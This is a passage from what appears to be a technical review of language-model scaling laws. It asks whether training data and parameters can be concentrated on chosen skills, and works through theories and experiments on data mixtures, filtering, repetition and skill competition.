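Michaud and colleagues first built a task with the structure the theory requires. Each input is a string of bits, and the first part identifies one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network must learn which three of the remaining 100 bits matter and output whether their sum is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rates. The results for model size were noisier than those for data.

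This shows that the mechanism can work, but the evidence that it explains language models is thinner. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, a public suite of language models, on about 10 million tokens. The loss of the six smallest followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. The largest broke the trend, so they left it out of the fit. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most predictions depend on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

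They then looked for the skills in a trained model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, assuming that similar gradients come from the same mechanism inside the model. Many of the groups made sense, such as one whose tokens all continued a sequence of numbers. If the theory holds, group sizes should follow a power law in rank with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24.

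The two figures agree within the uncertainty, which Michaud and colleagues put at 0.2 or more. But this test would have been hard to fail, because a slope of −1.24, give or take 0.2, allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss takes about 33 million times as many skills if α is 0.04, and about five times as many if it is 0.44. The sample also contained only tokens that a very small model already predicted well, whereas the scaling law concerns the skills that models have yet to learn.

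Zou and colleagues offer a more abstract version. They treat the reducible loss as a sum over patterns, each contributing its frequency times the fraction of it that the model has yet to learn. They assume that models learn frequent patterns first, so when patterns are ranked by frequency, there is a frontier with nearly everything before it learned and nearly everything after it unlearned. The reducible loss is then the total frequency of the patterns past the frontier.

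Zou and colleagues drop the assumption that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The frontier grows as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently an architecture uses its parameters, so the exponent for model size becomes γα. They also prove that the data exponent stays the same whether learning a pattern takes one example or many. However, they assume, rather than show, that the patterns are independent and that models learn them in order of frequency. These are the two claims for which the case for concentration most needs evidence.

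### The price of moving a skill forward

If these theories are roughly right, ordinary training already concentrates on what reduces the loss most. In the quantization model this is an assumption, and a theorem about features competing for a model's parameters gives conditions under which it holds. A developer would gain nothing by favouring a skill that is both common and valuable, since the model learns it early anyway. Concentrating resources on a skill would help only if the skill is more valuable than its contribution to the loss suggests.

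In spectral theories, the rate at which a mode reduces the loss depends on both its eigenvalue and the error along it, so a mode with a lot of error can still take a long time to learn if its eigenvalue is small. In that case, a developer might do better to change the model's features or the optimiser than to add data.

Take weights that fall as k^(−1.5), which corresponds to α = 0.5. The skill at rank 10 accounts for about 1.2% of the text and the skill at rank 1,000 for about 0.0012%. Raising the second to the weight of the first takes 1,000 times as much of its data. That sounds prohibitive, but the skill started from so little that it ends up with only about 1.2% of the mixture. Fifty such skills take about 38%. (They would take 60% if each needed 1.2% of the final mixture, but adding their text dilutes the skill at rank 10 as well.)

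Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more data the skills need. Suppose the developer has enough data for a model to learn the 500 most common skills, and data is the only bottleneck. The model could then learn a skill at rank 1,000 if it had 2.8 times as much data for that skill. Doing this for fifty such skills takes about 0.1% more text in total, and the model loses less than one other skill on average. Giving each of the fifty as much data as the skill at rank 10 would displace far more. Every other skill would be left with 62% of its former data, so the model would learn only about the 365 most common of them, losing 135 skills to gain 50.

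The calculation changes again when the number of parameters is the limit. If a model has room for exactly 500 skills, each added skill displaces another, however little data the new one needs. The developer gains whenever the added skills are worth more than the lowest-ranked skills they displace, which doesn't seem very hard to achieve.

The resource-intensive option makes more sense for someone who wants a small model. After the change, the fifty skills are among the first sixty that a model learns. A model with room for 60 skills could therefore learn all fifty, which previously would have required room for about 1,000. This is a fairly precise version of the argument in Beren Millidge's essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that curated text helps a model learn the wanted features sooner. The argument assumes that the developer knows which text teaches the skill, and that the skill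 can be learned without the more common ones that the small model now lacks. Michaud and colleagues suggest that skills may depend on one another in a hierarchy. In that case, moving a skill forward means moving its prerequisites forward too.

Real abilities are also much broader than these skills. If coding depends on thousands of quanta spread across the ranking, improving it requires moving all the ones the model hasn't already learned.

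Zou and colleagues make a more optimistic case for curation. In their example, the weights fall as k^(−1.15) for raw data and as k^(−2) for curated data. The data exponent is then 0.13 for raw data and 0.5 for curated data, so ten times the data cuts the reducible loss by 26% and 68% respectively. These values are illustrative and weren't measured on any corpus. More importantly, the two losses refer to different texts. Removing rare patterns from the data also removes them from the test, so the loss will fall faster even if some of the discarded patterns were worth having. Curation in Millidge's sense instead raises the frequency of wanted patterns, which may not change how steeply the distribution falls.

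### One curve, many sets of modes

A developer can't work out from the aggregate curve which skills to move. Suppose again that weights fall as k^(−1.5) and a model learns skills in order. In world A, a skill's value is proportional to its weight. In world B, all the value is split equally among the skills ranked 1,001 to 2,000. The model, the text and the training are identical in both worlds, so the loss curve is too.

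| Skills learned | Share of reducible loss remaining | Value obtained in world A | Value obtained in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 100% |

A scaling study would plot only the second column, which is the same in both worlds. In world A, a developer with room for 1,000 skills should leave the order of skills unchanged. In world B, the developer should use that room for skills 1,001 to 2,000. This would obtain all the value but leave more than 99% of the reducible loss, so the model would look very poor by the usual measure. World B is exaggerated, but any mixture of the two worlds would also fit the curve, because the calculation of the loss doesn't include value.

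The loss curve also doesn't determine how much extra data it takes to concentrate on particular skills, because in Zou and colleagues' account a measured exponent is the product γα. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 could mean γ = 1 and α = 0.083, or γ = 0.166 and α = 0.5. In the first case, raising a skill from rank 1,000 to the weight of rank 10 takes about 147 times its data, and fifty such skills fill about a quarter of the mixture. In the second case, it takes 1,000 times the data and the fifty skills fill 38% of the mixture, as before.

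A power law isn't good evidence that separate skills exist. Random-feature models have no discrete skills and learn no new features, but they produce a power law whenever the spectrum of their kernel has the right shape, which can come entirely from the covariance of the inputs. A power law can also arise without skill frequencies that follow one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) gives a rival account in which a network must get past barriers whose heights follow an exponential distribution. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the crossing times follow a power law.

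Natural spectra also may not be true power laws. Michaud and colleagues report that some of their curves of group size against rank did not look like clean power laws. If weights fell as k^(−1.5) down to rank 100 and as k^(−2) after that, raising a skill at rank 1,000 to the weight of the skill at rank 10 would take about 3,200 times the data. A developer who extrapolated from common skills would expect 1,000 times, and so would underestimate the data needed by a factor of about three.

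Fitting a formula with more terms to the aggregate curve may not reveal such bends. Zhao and Ren tried a similar approach with eight Pythia models, using the loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They fitted three formulas to the five smallest models and used them to predict the three largest. A plain power law had an average error of 4.7% on the small models and 22% on the large ones. Adding a constant for the irreducible loss cut the errors to 2.7% and 5.9%. A five-parameter version with several power-law terms had the lowest error on the small models, 2.1%, but the highest on the large ones, 33%.

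The fit fails because power laws with similar exponents look almost alike over a narrow range of sizes. Very different combinations of them fit the data nearly equally well, so noise determines which one fits best. This isn't surprising with only five models, and a wider range of sizes would help. But a developer interested in skills would want to recover thousands of modes, and this fit failed with only a handful of terms.

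### Dividing data among domains

Measuring the domains separately avoids some of these problems. Zhao and Ren work out the best division of a training set when a developer already knows how the loss on each domain responds to data. Let *D* be the total number of tokens and w_k the share that goes to domain *k*. They assume that the reducible loss due to limited data is

Σ π_k · B_k · (w_k · D)^(−β_k)

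where π_k is the weight that the developer gives the domain in the evaluation, B_k measures its difficulty and β_k is its scaling exponent. Each domain improves only with its own data. These are essentially the favourable assumptions behind the earlier calculation about code, except that the exponents can now differ.

At the best division, moving a token from any domain to any other would gain nothing. Setting the marginal gains equal to a common value, ν, gives

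w_k = (π_k · B_k · β_k · D^(−β_k) / ν)^(1/(β_k+1))

The developer adjusts ν until the shares add up to 1. This procedure is called "water-filling" because it resembles pouring water into connected vessels until it settles at a single level. Zhao and Ren prove that every budget has exactly one best division and that every domain gets some data.

Zhao and Ren also prove that the best division changes as the budget grows. The model soon has little left to gain from domains it learns quickly, so the shares shift towards the domain with the smallest exponent, or towards several if they tie. For example, if two domains have exponents of 0.5 and 0.2, and the slower one should have 30% of some budget, it should have about 67% of a budget 1,000 times larger. They derive bounds on how quickly the shares shift, along with a schedule for a developer who doesn't know in advance how long training will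 last. In a simulation that satisfied their assumptions, the schedule needed 35% fewer tokens than sampling all domains equally.

The theorem supports increasingly concentrating resources on a few domains, but these are the domains that learn slowest, which need not be the valuable ones. With a large enough budget, a domain of little importance will get almost all the data if it learns slowly enough. The developer has to supply each domain's importance, π_k, which strongly affects the allocation at any given budget. For domains with an exponent of 0.1, making one of them ten times as important multiplies its data by about eight relative to the others.

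The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that domains don't interact. Zhao and Ren derive a correction for domains that help or hinder one another, but it is valid only while the interactions are weak. They note that if the interactions keep a fixed strength while the budget grows, they eventually dominate, which would make the result hard to apply at frontier scale. Zhao and Ren also show how to cap a domain's share at the text available, which matters because repeating data helps only up to a point.

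They tested the approach on RegMix, a public benchmark of models trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. They fitted formulas to the losses of 1-million-parameter models trained on 512 mixtures, then predicted the losses for 256 other mixtures. Treating each domain's loss as a power law in a single domain's share cut the average prediction error by 38% compared with a linear formula. Including effects between domains increased the reduction to 56%, so these effects are fairly large even in tiny models.

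They then used the formulas from the tiny models to rank 64 mixtures for models with 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation with the actual results was 0.74 without interactions and 0.77 with them, against 0.37 for the linear formula, and both versions picked the best of the 64. Ignoring the interactions therefore did little harm when choosing a mixture at that size. However, the runs at each model size all used the same number of tokens, so they hardly test the theorem's main prediction, that the best mixture should shift towards the slowest domains as the budget grows.

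## Experiments that give chosen skills more training data

Several research teams have trained models on different mixtures of text and measured the results separately for each skill or domain. The case for concentration assumes that developers can direct resources to a chosen skill and that the gain there is worth more than the loss elsewhere, and these experiments test both assumptions directly. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is patchy because most of the teams measured gains in the chosen skill much more carefully than losses in the others.

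### Knowledge questions and code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best model size for a given amount of compute depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Their standard mixture was 58.4% text rich in facts, 19.9% code and 21.7% other text. They measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 test datasets, nine for knowledge and ten for code. Some of the knowledge questions came from a reading test with the passages removed, so the model had to answer from memory.

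To guard against seeing patterns in noise, Roberts and colleagues formed their hypotheses on about half of the datasets before looking at the rest. They compared the best model sizes with a baseline for general text from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In both halves, the best model for every knowledge dataset was larger than the baseline and was trained on fewer tokens, while the best model for every code dataset was smaller and was trained on more. The two halves were not fully independent, since the same four benchmarks supplied the knowledge questions in both, but the pattern is very consistent.

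The unequal mixture could produce this pattern by itself. If code and knowledge follow the same loss formula and each improves only with its own text, the skill with less text needs a longer training run to include enough of it. At fixed compute, a longer run means a smaller model. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best model size is proportional to the skill's share of the text raised to the power 0.51. Knowledge's share was 2.9 times code's, so its best model would be about 1.7 times larger even if the two skills were otherwise identical.

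Roberts and colleagues therefore made nine new data mixtures and trained 16 models on each. In these mixtures, the share of code ranged from 11% to more than 80%, or the share of knowledge from 22% to 85%. All of these runs used the smallest compute budget, 6 × 10^18 FLOP, because repeating them at the larger budgets would have meant training well over 1,000 more models.

More code in the training data lowered the loss on code and raised the best model size for it, as the calculation above suggests. Knowledge showed the same pattern less clearly, perhaps because code is easy to identify while facts are scattered through many kinds of text. At equal shares, knowledge still needed a larger model than code, and its best size rose faster as its share grew. So the data mixture explains only part of the original difference. Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts take up more parameters because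 they are harder to compress than code, but they did not test this directly.

This is reasonable evidence that two measured skills can respond differently to the same resources. However, it covers only one pair of skills, and the part that separates the effect of the skills from the effect of the data mixture comes from a single, very small budget.

### How much compute the extra code was worth

In a footnote, Roberts and colleagues report that adding code to the mixture lowered the loss on code more than moving to the next compute budget did. A compute-equivalent gain would express this improvement as the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old mixture to match the new mixture's loss on code. Calculating it would require the compute budgets, which the paper does not list.

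If the budgets were evenly spaced, each would be 2.2 times the last. But researchers often choose budgets that are 1, 3 or 6 times a power of ten, which gives exactly nine values from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026), which studies a different kind of model, uses this pattern starting at 6 × 10^18. If Roberts and colleagues did the same, their second budget was 10^19, only 1.67 times the first. It is therefore safer to read the result as a gain of at least 1.7 for code at the smallest budget. The footnote does not give the share of code that achieved it.

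The gain from raising code's share of the training text also has a rough ceiling. If a model improves at code only by training on code, its loss on code depends only on the product of compute and code's share of the text. Raising that share from 20% to 84%, the highest the paper mentions, would then lower the loss as much as using 4.2 times the compute, at any scale. If other text also helps with code, the gain is smaller, because the new mixture has less of that text. The gain could exceed 4.2 times only if the other text was doing harm, for example by taking up parameters that code could have used.

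On the same assumption, the loss elsewhere is about as large as the gain in code. If all the other data shrank evenly to make room for code, knowledge would keep only a fifth of its tokens, which would be like training it with a fifth of the compute.

As the share of code rose, loss increased on nearly all the knowledge datasets, though MMLU was too noisy to judge in the second half. Loss on general web text also rose steadily. Roberts and colleagues plot these losses but do not convert them into compute, so their study does not settle whether the gains on code justified the higher losses elsewhere. The experiments also used only about one 80-millionth of frontier compute.

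### What the validation text changes

Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a validation set, a sample of text held back from training. Roberts and colleagues compared three validation sets: FineWeb (general web pages), FineWeb-Edu (its more educational pages) and The Stack (code). Loss on the first two closely tracked results on knowledge questions, and loss on The Stack tracked results on code, but no set tracked both.

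The paper gives several percentages for how much the best model size then varies, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Change in best model size | What was varied | Training compute | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 50% | Validation set | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | Altered mixtures with a high ratio of knowledge to code |
| Over 30% | Validation set | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | Standard |
| Over 10% | Validation set | Each of the three largest budgets | Standard |
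| 30% or more | Ratio of code to knowledge, with one validation set | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | Varied |

The table treats the 50% as the gap between validation sets, following the results section and its plots. The introduction instead describes it as the variation for a single skill across mixtures.

Because loss changes little near the best model size, none of these errors would waste much compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model that is 10% too large needs about 0.3% more compute, and one that is 50% too large needs about 6% more. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the Llama 3 data. It estimates that the published method overstated the best number of tokens by about 60%, wasting 6.5% of the training compute.

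That method, which Roberts and colleagues also used, fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve and takes its lowest point, but the true curves are not parabolas. In noise-free simulations, Czech and colleagues found errors of up to 35% in the best number of tokens when the curve was lopsided and the tested model sizes were poorly centred. The errors were much smaller for curves like Chinchilla's, but a 10% difference between validation sets could still be partly an artefact of the fit.

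Validation text matters far more when a developer uses it to choose the mixture. Loss on FineWeb was lowest with the least code and loss on The Stack was lowest with the most, so a developer who relied on only one of them would choose a mixture at one end of the tested range. Roberts and colleagues also found that code and knowledge have the same best model size when code is about 2.1 times as common as knowledge in the mixture, or 2.7 times when measured on the second half of the datasets. But loss on general web text was worse with that mixture than with the standard one, so it isn't clear that matching the two sizes is useful.

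### Predicting each domain's loss from the mixture

Large developers have mostly chosen data mixtures by trial and error. For Llama 3, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used the results to predict how a large model would perform on it. Meta settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% non-English text.

A data-mixing law replaces some of these trials with a formula. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, propose

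L = E + 1 / (Σ C_i · h_i^γ_i) + A / N^α + B / D^β

where *L* is the loss on one target domain and h_i is the share of the training text that comes from domain *i*. C_i measures how much text from domain *i* helps with the target, and γ_i how quickly that help diminishes. The rest is the Chinchilla formula. Each target domain needs its own fit, so code can help with encyclopedia articles by a different amount than encyclopedia articles help with code. With seven domains, a fit has 19 constants, and covering all seven as targets takes 133.

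Shukor and colleagues call this the additive law, because the mixture term doesn't interact with size or data. In a second version, the joint law, *A* and *B* also depend on the mixture. They fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on four new mixtures and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.31% on C4, the filtered web crawl, to 4.45% on Wikipedia, and was 1.17% on code. The joint law more than halved the error on Wikipedia but roughly doubled it on code.

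These predictions are good by the standards of the field, but even a small percentage error in total loss can matter. An error of 4% on Wikipedia is larger than the predicted gap of about 1.3% between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the law could fail to predict a difference between mixtures that users would notice.

The fit also took a lot of compute. The small runs used about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, four times as much as training the 7-billion-parameter model once. Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough, which would considerably reduce the compute needed.

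They also tested whether the method produces a better model. They chose a data mixture to minimise the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use to train chatbots, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on that mixture. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size on the same number of tokens, with the data in its original proportions.

The targeted model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 25% for the other, and 67% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, compared with 51%. Its median score on a wider set of tasks was 58, compared with 52. It scored three points lower on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, and was within a point on the other five benchmarks. The targeted mixture clearly did better in a fair comparison at equal training compute, not counting the compute used for the fit.

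It is less clear how much this result supports concentrating resources. The second model scored at chance on MMLU, which has four options per question, and close to chance on BoolQ, so the biggest gains came from rising above chance. OpenHermes is also a broad target. Shukor and colleagues did not report separate scores for code or mathematics, where a model tuned for something else might have lost more. They did find that the targeted model had a higher average loss on the seven training domains than a model whose data mixture they had chosen to minimize that average.

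If a target domain is in the training mixture, an unlimited model with unlimited text would learn it perfectly, whatever the mixture. Its only extra loss would come from uncertainty about which domain a document belongs to. For a domain with 5% of the text and documents of 1,000 tokens, that uncertainty adds at most ln(20)/1,000, or about 0.003 nats per token. The additive law's mixture term, however, never shrinks, so it implies that a model trained on the wrong mixture stays behind however large it gets. Any penalty in the fit above this limit reflects the limits of the models used to fit the law, and extrapolating it to frontier scale would overstate the value of a good mixture.

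The law also implies that the same mixture is best at every scale, whereas Zhao and Ren's theorem implies that the best mixture shifts with scale towards slow-learning domains. The joint law allows such shifts, and for models trained on both images and text it predicted that larger models should train on more text. Yet in those experiments, mixtures chosen using the two laws performed about equally well, probably because the range of model sizes was too narrow to show a difference. Researchers are still comparing formulas at small scale. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its own theory against four earlier laws by extrapolating from 200 million parameters to 700 million. If a domain needs some minimum share of the data before a model learns it at all, all smooth formulas of this kind would miss that threshold.

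### Pruning, filtering and repeated text

Shukor and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of fresh text in every domain. But valuable text is often scarce, and past work on data selection shows how much this assumption matters.

Sorscher and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that discarding the right training examples can make error fall faster than a power law as the dataset grows. In their theory, a good enough ranking of examples could make the error fall exponentially, so that halving it would take only a fixed number of extra examples. They observed better-than-power-law scaling in image classifiers trained on three standard datasets. The classifiers were tested on the same task they were trained on, so the result shows what removing redundant examples can do, but not how much improving one skill weakens another.

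The theory depends on the quality of the ranking. A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that methods that prune data by scoring each example generally fail when they keep about 30% of the data or less. This is a serious problem because heavy pruning was supposed to make the escape from the power law possible.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection, that good data runs out. They sorted web data into pools by quality and used it to train CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A developer with a small compute budget can train on the best pool alone. With a larger budget, the developer has to repeat that pool, and each repetition improves the model less.

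For example, suppose the first pass through the best pool is worth 1, the first pass through the next two pools is worth 0.8 and 0.6, and each repeat of a pool is worth half the previous pass through it. With a budget of one pass, the best pool yields the most. With a budget of six, repeating the best pool six times yields 1.97, while going through all three pools twice yields 3.6. So the best amount of filtering falls as compute grows, which is why Goyal and colleagues say that developers can't choose a filter without knowing the budget. Their pools differ in quality, not skill, so these results also don't measure any loss in other skills.

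Work since 2025 supports the reversal but finds it less severe. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best share of documents to keep rises with compute. The most detailed evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, for which Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 language models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of target text, such as German or mathematics, with as much general text as each run needed.

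The number of passes through the target text is

r = h · D_total / D_target

where *h* is its share of the mixture, D_total is the length of the run and D_target is the number of distinct target tokens. Earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repeating a whole dataset up to about four times is nearly as good as fresh text. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes could reach 15 to 20 when only the target text repeats. They attribute this to the fresh general text, which keeps the model from simply memorising the target.

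They express the value of repeated text as a number of effective tokens:

D_T = D_target · (1 + r₁ · (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If r₁ were 10, twenty passes through the same text would help about as much as one pass through 9.5 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes could help more than one pass through 11 times as much.

Sedova and colleagues scored web documents for quality and limited the top 1% to 26 million tokens. For runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, a target set from the top 5% gave the lowest loss. In longer runs, the top 10% did better. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. This extends the reversal that Goyal and colleagues had described to language models, with general text in the mixture. The crossover came at 5 billion tokens because the researchers allowed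 so little good text, and a developer with more of it could filter strictly for longer.

Ignoring repetition leads to inefficient data mixtures. Sedova and colleagues tested a mixing law like Shukor's that counts every repeated token as new. In the median case, the mixture it predicted to be best wasted 88% of the training tokens, meaning that the truly best mixture would have reached the same loss with 12% as many tokens. Their own formula still wasted 26%.

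In their main results, Sedova and colleagues report only the loss on the target text, and they do not say how much worse the model became at English when it saw more German. One experiment suggests that targets may compete with each other. When they trained a model on scarce Wikipedia text and scarce scientific papers together, its average loss on the two was higher than the average for models trained with only one of the two as the target, even after they tuned the number of passes for each.

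### How much valuable text a large run needs

Repetition also limits how far a developer can concentrate a very large run on chosen skills. The best training set size under the Llama 3 scaling law was about 16.55 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Giving mathematics and reasoning 25% of that, as Meta's mixture did, takes about 4.1 trillion tokens. The developer needs roughly 200 billion distinct tokens to reach that total in 20 passes over the data, or about a trillion to reach it in four. A specialised collection of 1 billion tokens could fill only about 0.1% of the run even at 20 passes.

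It is uncertain whether 20 passes would be too many for a model that large. In the experiments by Sedova and colleagues, the best number of passes was higher for longer runs but lower for larger models, and their largest model was about 500 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.

A developer can also save the valuable text for the end of training. Meta did this in a final phase called annealing, in which it lowered the learning rate to zero and increased the share of high-quality code and mathematics. To see how much targeted text could help, Meta tried annealing on the training problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the improvement for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

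The extra mathematics data helped the small model a great deal but did almost nothing for the large one. Meta's researchers conclude that the large model was already good enough at reasoning not to need specific examples. It may also have had less room to improve, at least on the easier problems. The comparison covers only the two targeted benchmarks, so it does not show whether the extra data made either model worse at anything else.

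## Experiments on how skills compete for a model's parameters

Meta's results with extra mathematics text suggest that the value of concentrating data depends on a model's capacity. Several research teams have studied this by training networks on many tasks at once and seeing which ones they learn. Their results help show whether a developer can direct parameters to a chosen skill, and how much worse the model becomes at other skills.

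### Whether a small model can catch up

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, ask why large models learn tasks that small ones don't. A small model may need more text, or it may fall short however much text it gets. They take the loss of a compute-optimal model with *N* parameters to fall as N^(−γ), and its loss after unlimited text to fall as N^(−α). They give γ = 0.34 and α ≈ 0.46, citing the Chinchilla study for α, and argue from α > γ that a small model never learns some part of the data, even with unlimited text.

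Huang and colleagues give exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data, but the exponents in the Chinchilla loss formula are 0.34 and 0.28. Their numbers look like a different quantity from the Chinchilla study, the exponents for how fast the best model size and the best amount of text grow with compute.

The formula also has no room for two different exponents. At the compute-optimal split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the penalty for limited data is α/β times the penalty for limited size. The reducible loss is then

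L_C(N) − E = (1 + α/β) · A / N^α

With unlimited text the data penalty disappears, which leaves

L_∞(N) − E = A / N^α

Both fall with the same exponent, α, and the gap between them is a constant factor of 1 + 0.34/0.28, or 2.21. A small model with unlimited text therefore matches a compute-optimal large one when

N_small / N_large = 2.21^(−1/0.34) ≈ 0.10

A model less than about a tenth the size of a larger one can never match it. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the limit is about 15%.

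So the conclusion holds, but for a different reason, which changes how the limit varies with model size. With a constant factor, the limit is the same fraction of the larger model at every size, whereas with the paper's exponents that fraction would shrink by a factor of about 1.8 each time the larger model grew tenfold. Small models would then look steadily better by comparison. The limit of a tenth also assumes that the large model stops training at the compute-optimal amount of text. Developers often train for longer, which makes it even harder for a small model to catch up.

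These results are all for aggregate loss, so they don't show whether the small model is slightly worse at everything or fails at certain tasks entirely.

### Which features a small model keeps

To separate these cases, Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. In each task, the network has to reproduce a set of features of its input, some of which vary more than others and so contribute more to the error. All tasks share one layer, whose width *N* is its number of units, and this layer feeds a separate output layer for each task. No two tasks share a feature, so they compete only for capacity in the shared layer.

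They prove that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the largest utility,

u_{k,j} = π_k · λ_{k,j}

where π_k is the frequency of task *k* and λ_{k,j} is the variance of its *j*-th feature. The proof is short. The loss equals the total utility of all features minus the utility that the shared layer captures, and a layer with *N* units captures the most when it lines up with the *N* largest eigenvalues of the frequency-weighted covariance matrix. These features are spectral modes, with the frequency of each task built into the eigenvalues.

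A small example shows that a slight shift in data toward a task can improve it greatly, while a much larger shift can have no effect. Suppose there are two tasks, with 95% and 5% of the data, and the features of each have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, while the rare task's best is 0.05, so a network with four units uses all of them for the common task. If the developer raises the rare task's share to 6%, its best feature overtakes the common task's fourth and replaces it in the network. The network now captures 61% of the rare task's variance instead of none, and loses about 4% of the common task's. Raising the rare task's share further changes nothing until it reaches 31%.

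The trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, including on tasks that made up only 0.25% of the examples. In the simplest version, where each task had a single feature, a network of width *N* learned almost exactly the *N* most common tasks. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not get a network to learn the remaining tasks. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility still predicted the order in which the networks learned them, but frequency alone no longer did.

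The result is clear, but it comes from a simplified setup in which the tasks share no features and the network has a separate output layer for each. The experiment therefore assumes that skills are separable and can't test whether they are. If coding and mathematics share features, a unit used for one also helps with the other, and the trade-off is weaker than in the example.

### How small models forget rare tasks

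The theorem describes the result of training, and Huang and colleagues also explain how training reaches it. They show that the common tasks' updates to the shared layer shrink as the network learns those tasks. A wide network soon learns almost all it can from the common tasks, so their updates hardly disturb anything else, but a narrow network never fully learns them, and their updates keep overwriting whatever it has learned from a rare task.

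The simplest case is a single unit that can align with either of two tasks. If each update has size η, and *G* updates from the common task follow one from the rare task, the unit's alignment with the rare task shrinks to about (1 − 2η)^G of what it was. With η = 0.01, about 13% remains after 100 updates and practically nothing after 1,000.

To test this, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then inserted all the missed examples at once, so its overall frequency stayed the same. The narrow networks learned some of the task at each insertion and forgot it before the next, while the wide networks retained enough to improve from one insertion to the next.

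They then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained five sizes of OLMo, an open family of models, on up to 210 billion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus. The sizes are labelled 4M to 4B but actually range from 7.0 million to 4.7 billion parameters. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the text. Each task assigns hidden values from 0 to 99 to 100 random tokens. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and must predict whether the first has the smaller value. In modular addition, it must predict the token whose value is their sum, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and they held back half so that a model could not pass by memorising.

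Task examples appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a model saw about 5,000 examples over a full run of about 50,000 batches, or each training example roughly once. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. On modular addition, only the larger models that saw frequent examples went from memorising to solving new cases.

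The most useful result for the case for concentration came from increasing the number of comparison examples per batch from one to ten. At one per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at a different loss. At ten or more, models with the same loss on general text had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size. Each example is four tokens and a batch holds about 4.2 million, so going from one to ten raised the task's share of the text from roughly 0.0001% to 0.001%. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

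That seems right for a task this narrow, since a lookup among 100 tokens is much closer to one of the quantization model's discrete skills than to coding. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how the insertions affected other abilities, but the insertions made up only 0.001% of the text, so any effect must have been small.

Some evidence suggests that forgetting is the cause. When the researchers bunched the same number of examples into rarer and larger doses, up to 100 examples every 100 batches, the models learned the task less well. A developer can therefore help a model learn a skill better by spreading the examples more evenly, without changing their share of the data. Saving valuable text for the end of training, as Meta did, also avoids forgetting, because no later text can overwrite what the model learned from it.

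They also used cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, to measure how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task. The average was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and close to zero (± 0.02) in the 1B model. This fits the idea that tasks interfere with each other more often in a small model, but the measurement covers only a few selected neurons, and nobody tested whether the small model would learn the task if the interference were removed.

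### Thresholds in the data mixture

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues found similar thresholds with very different material. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They then trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text, and tested how many of the facts each model could recall.

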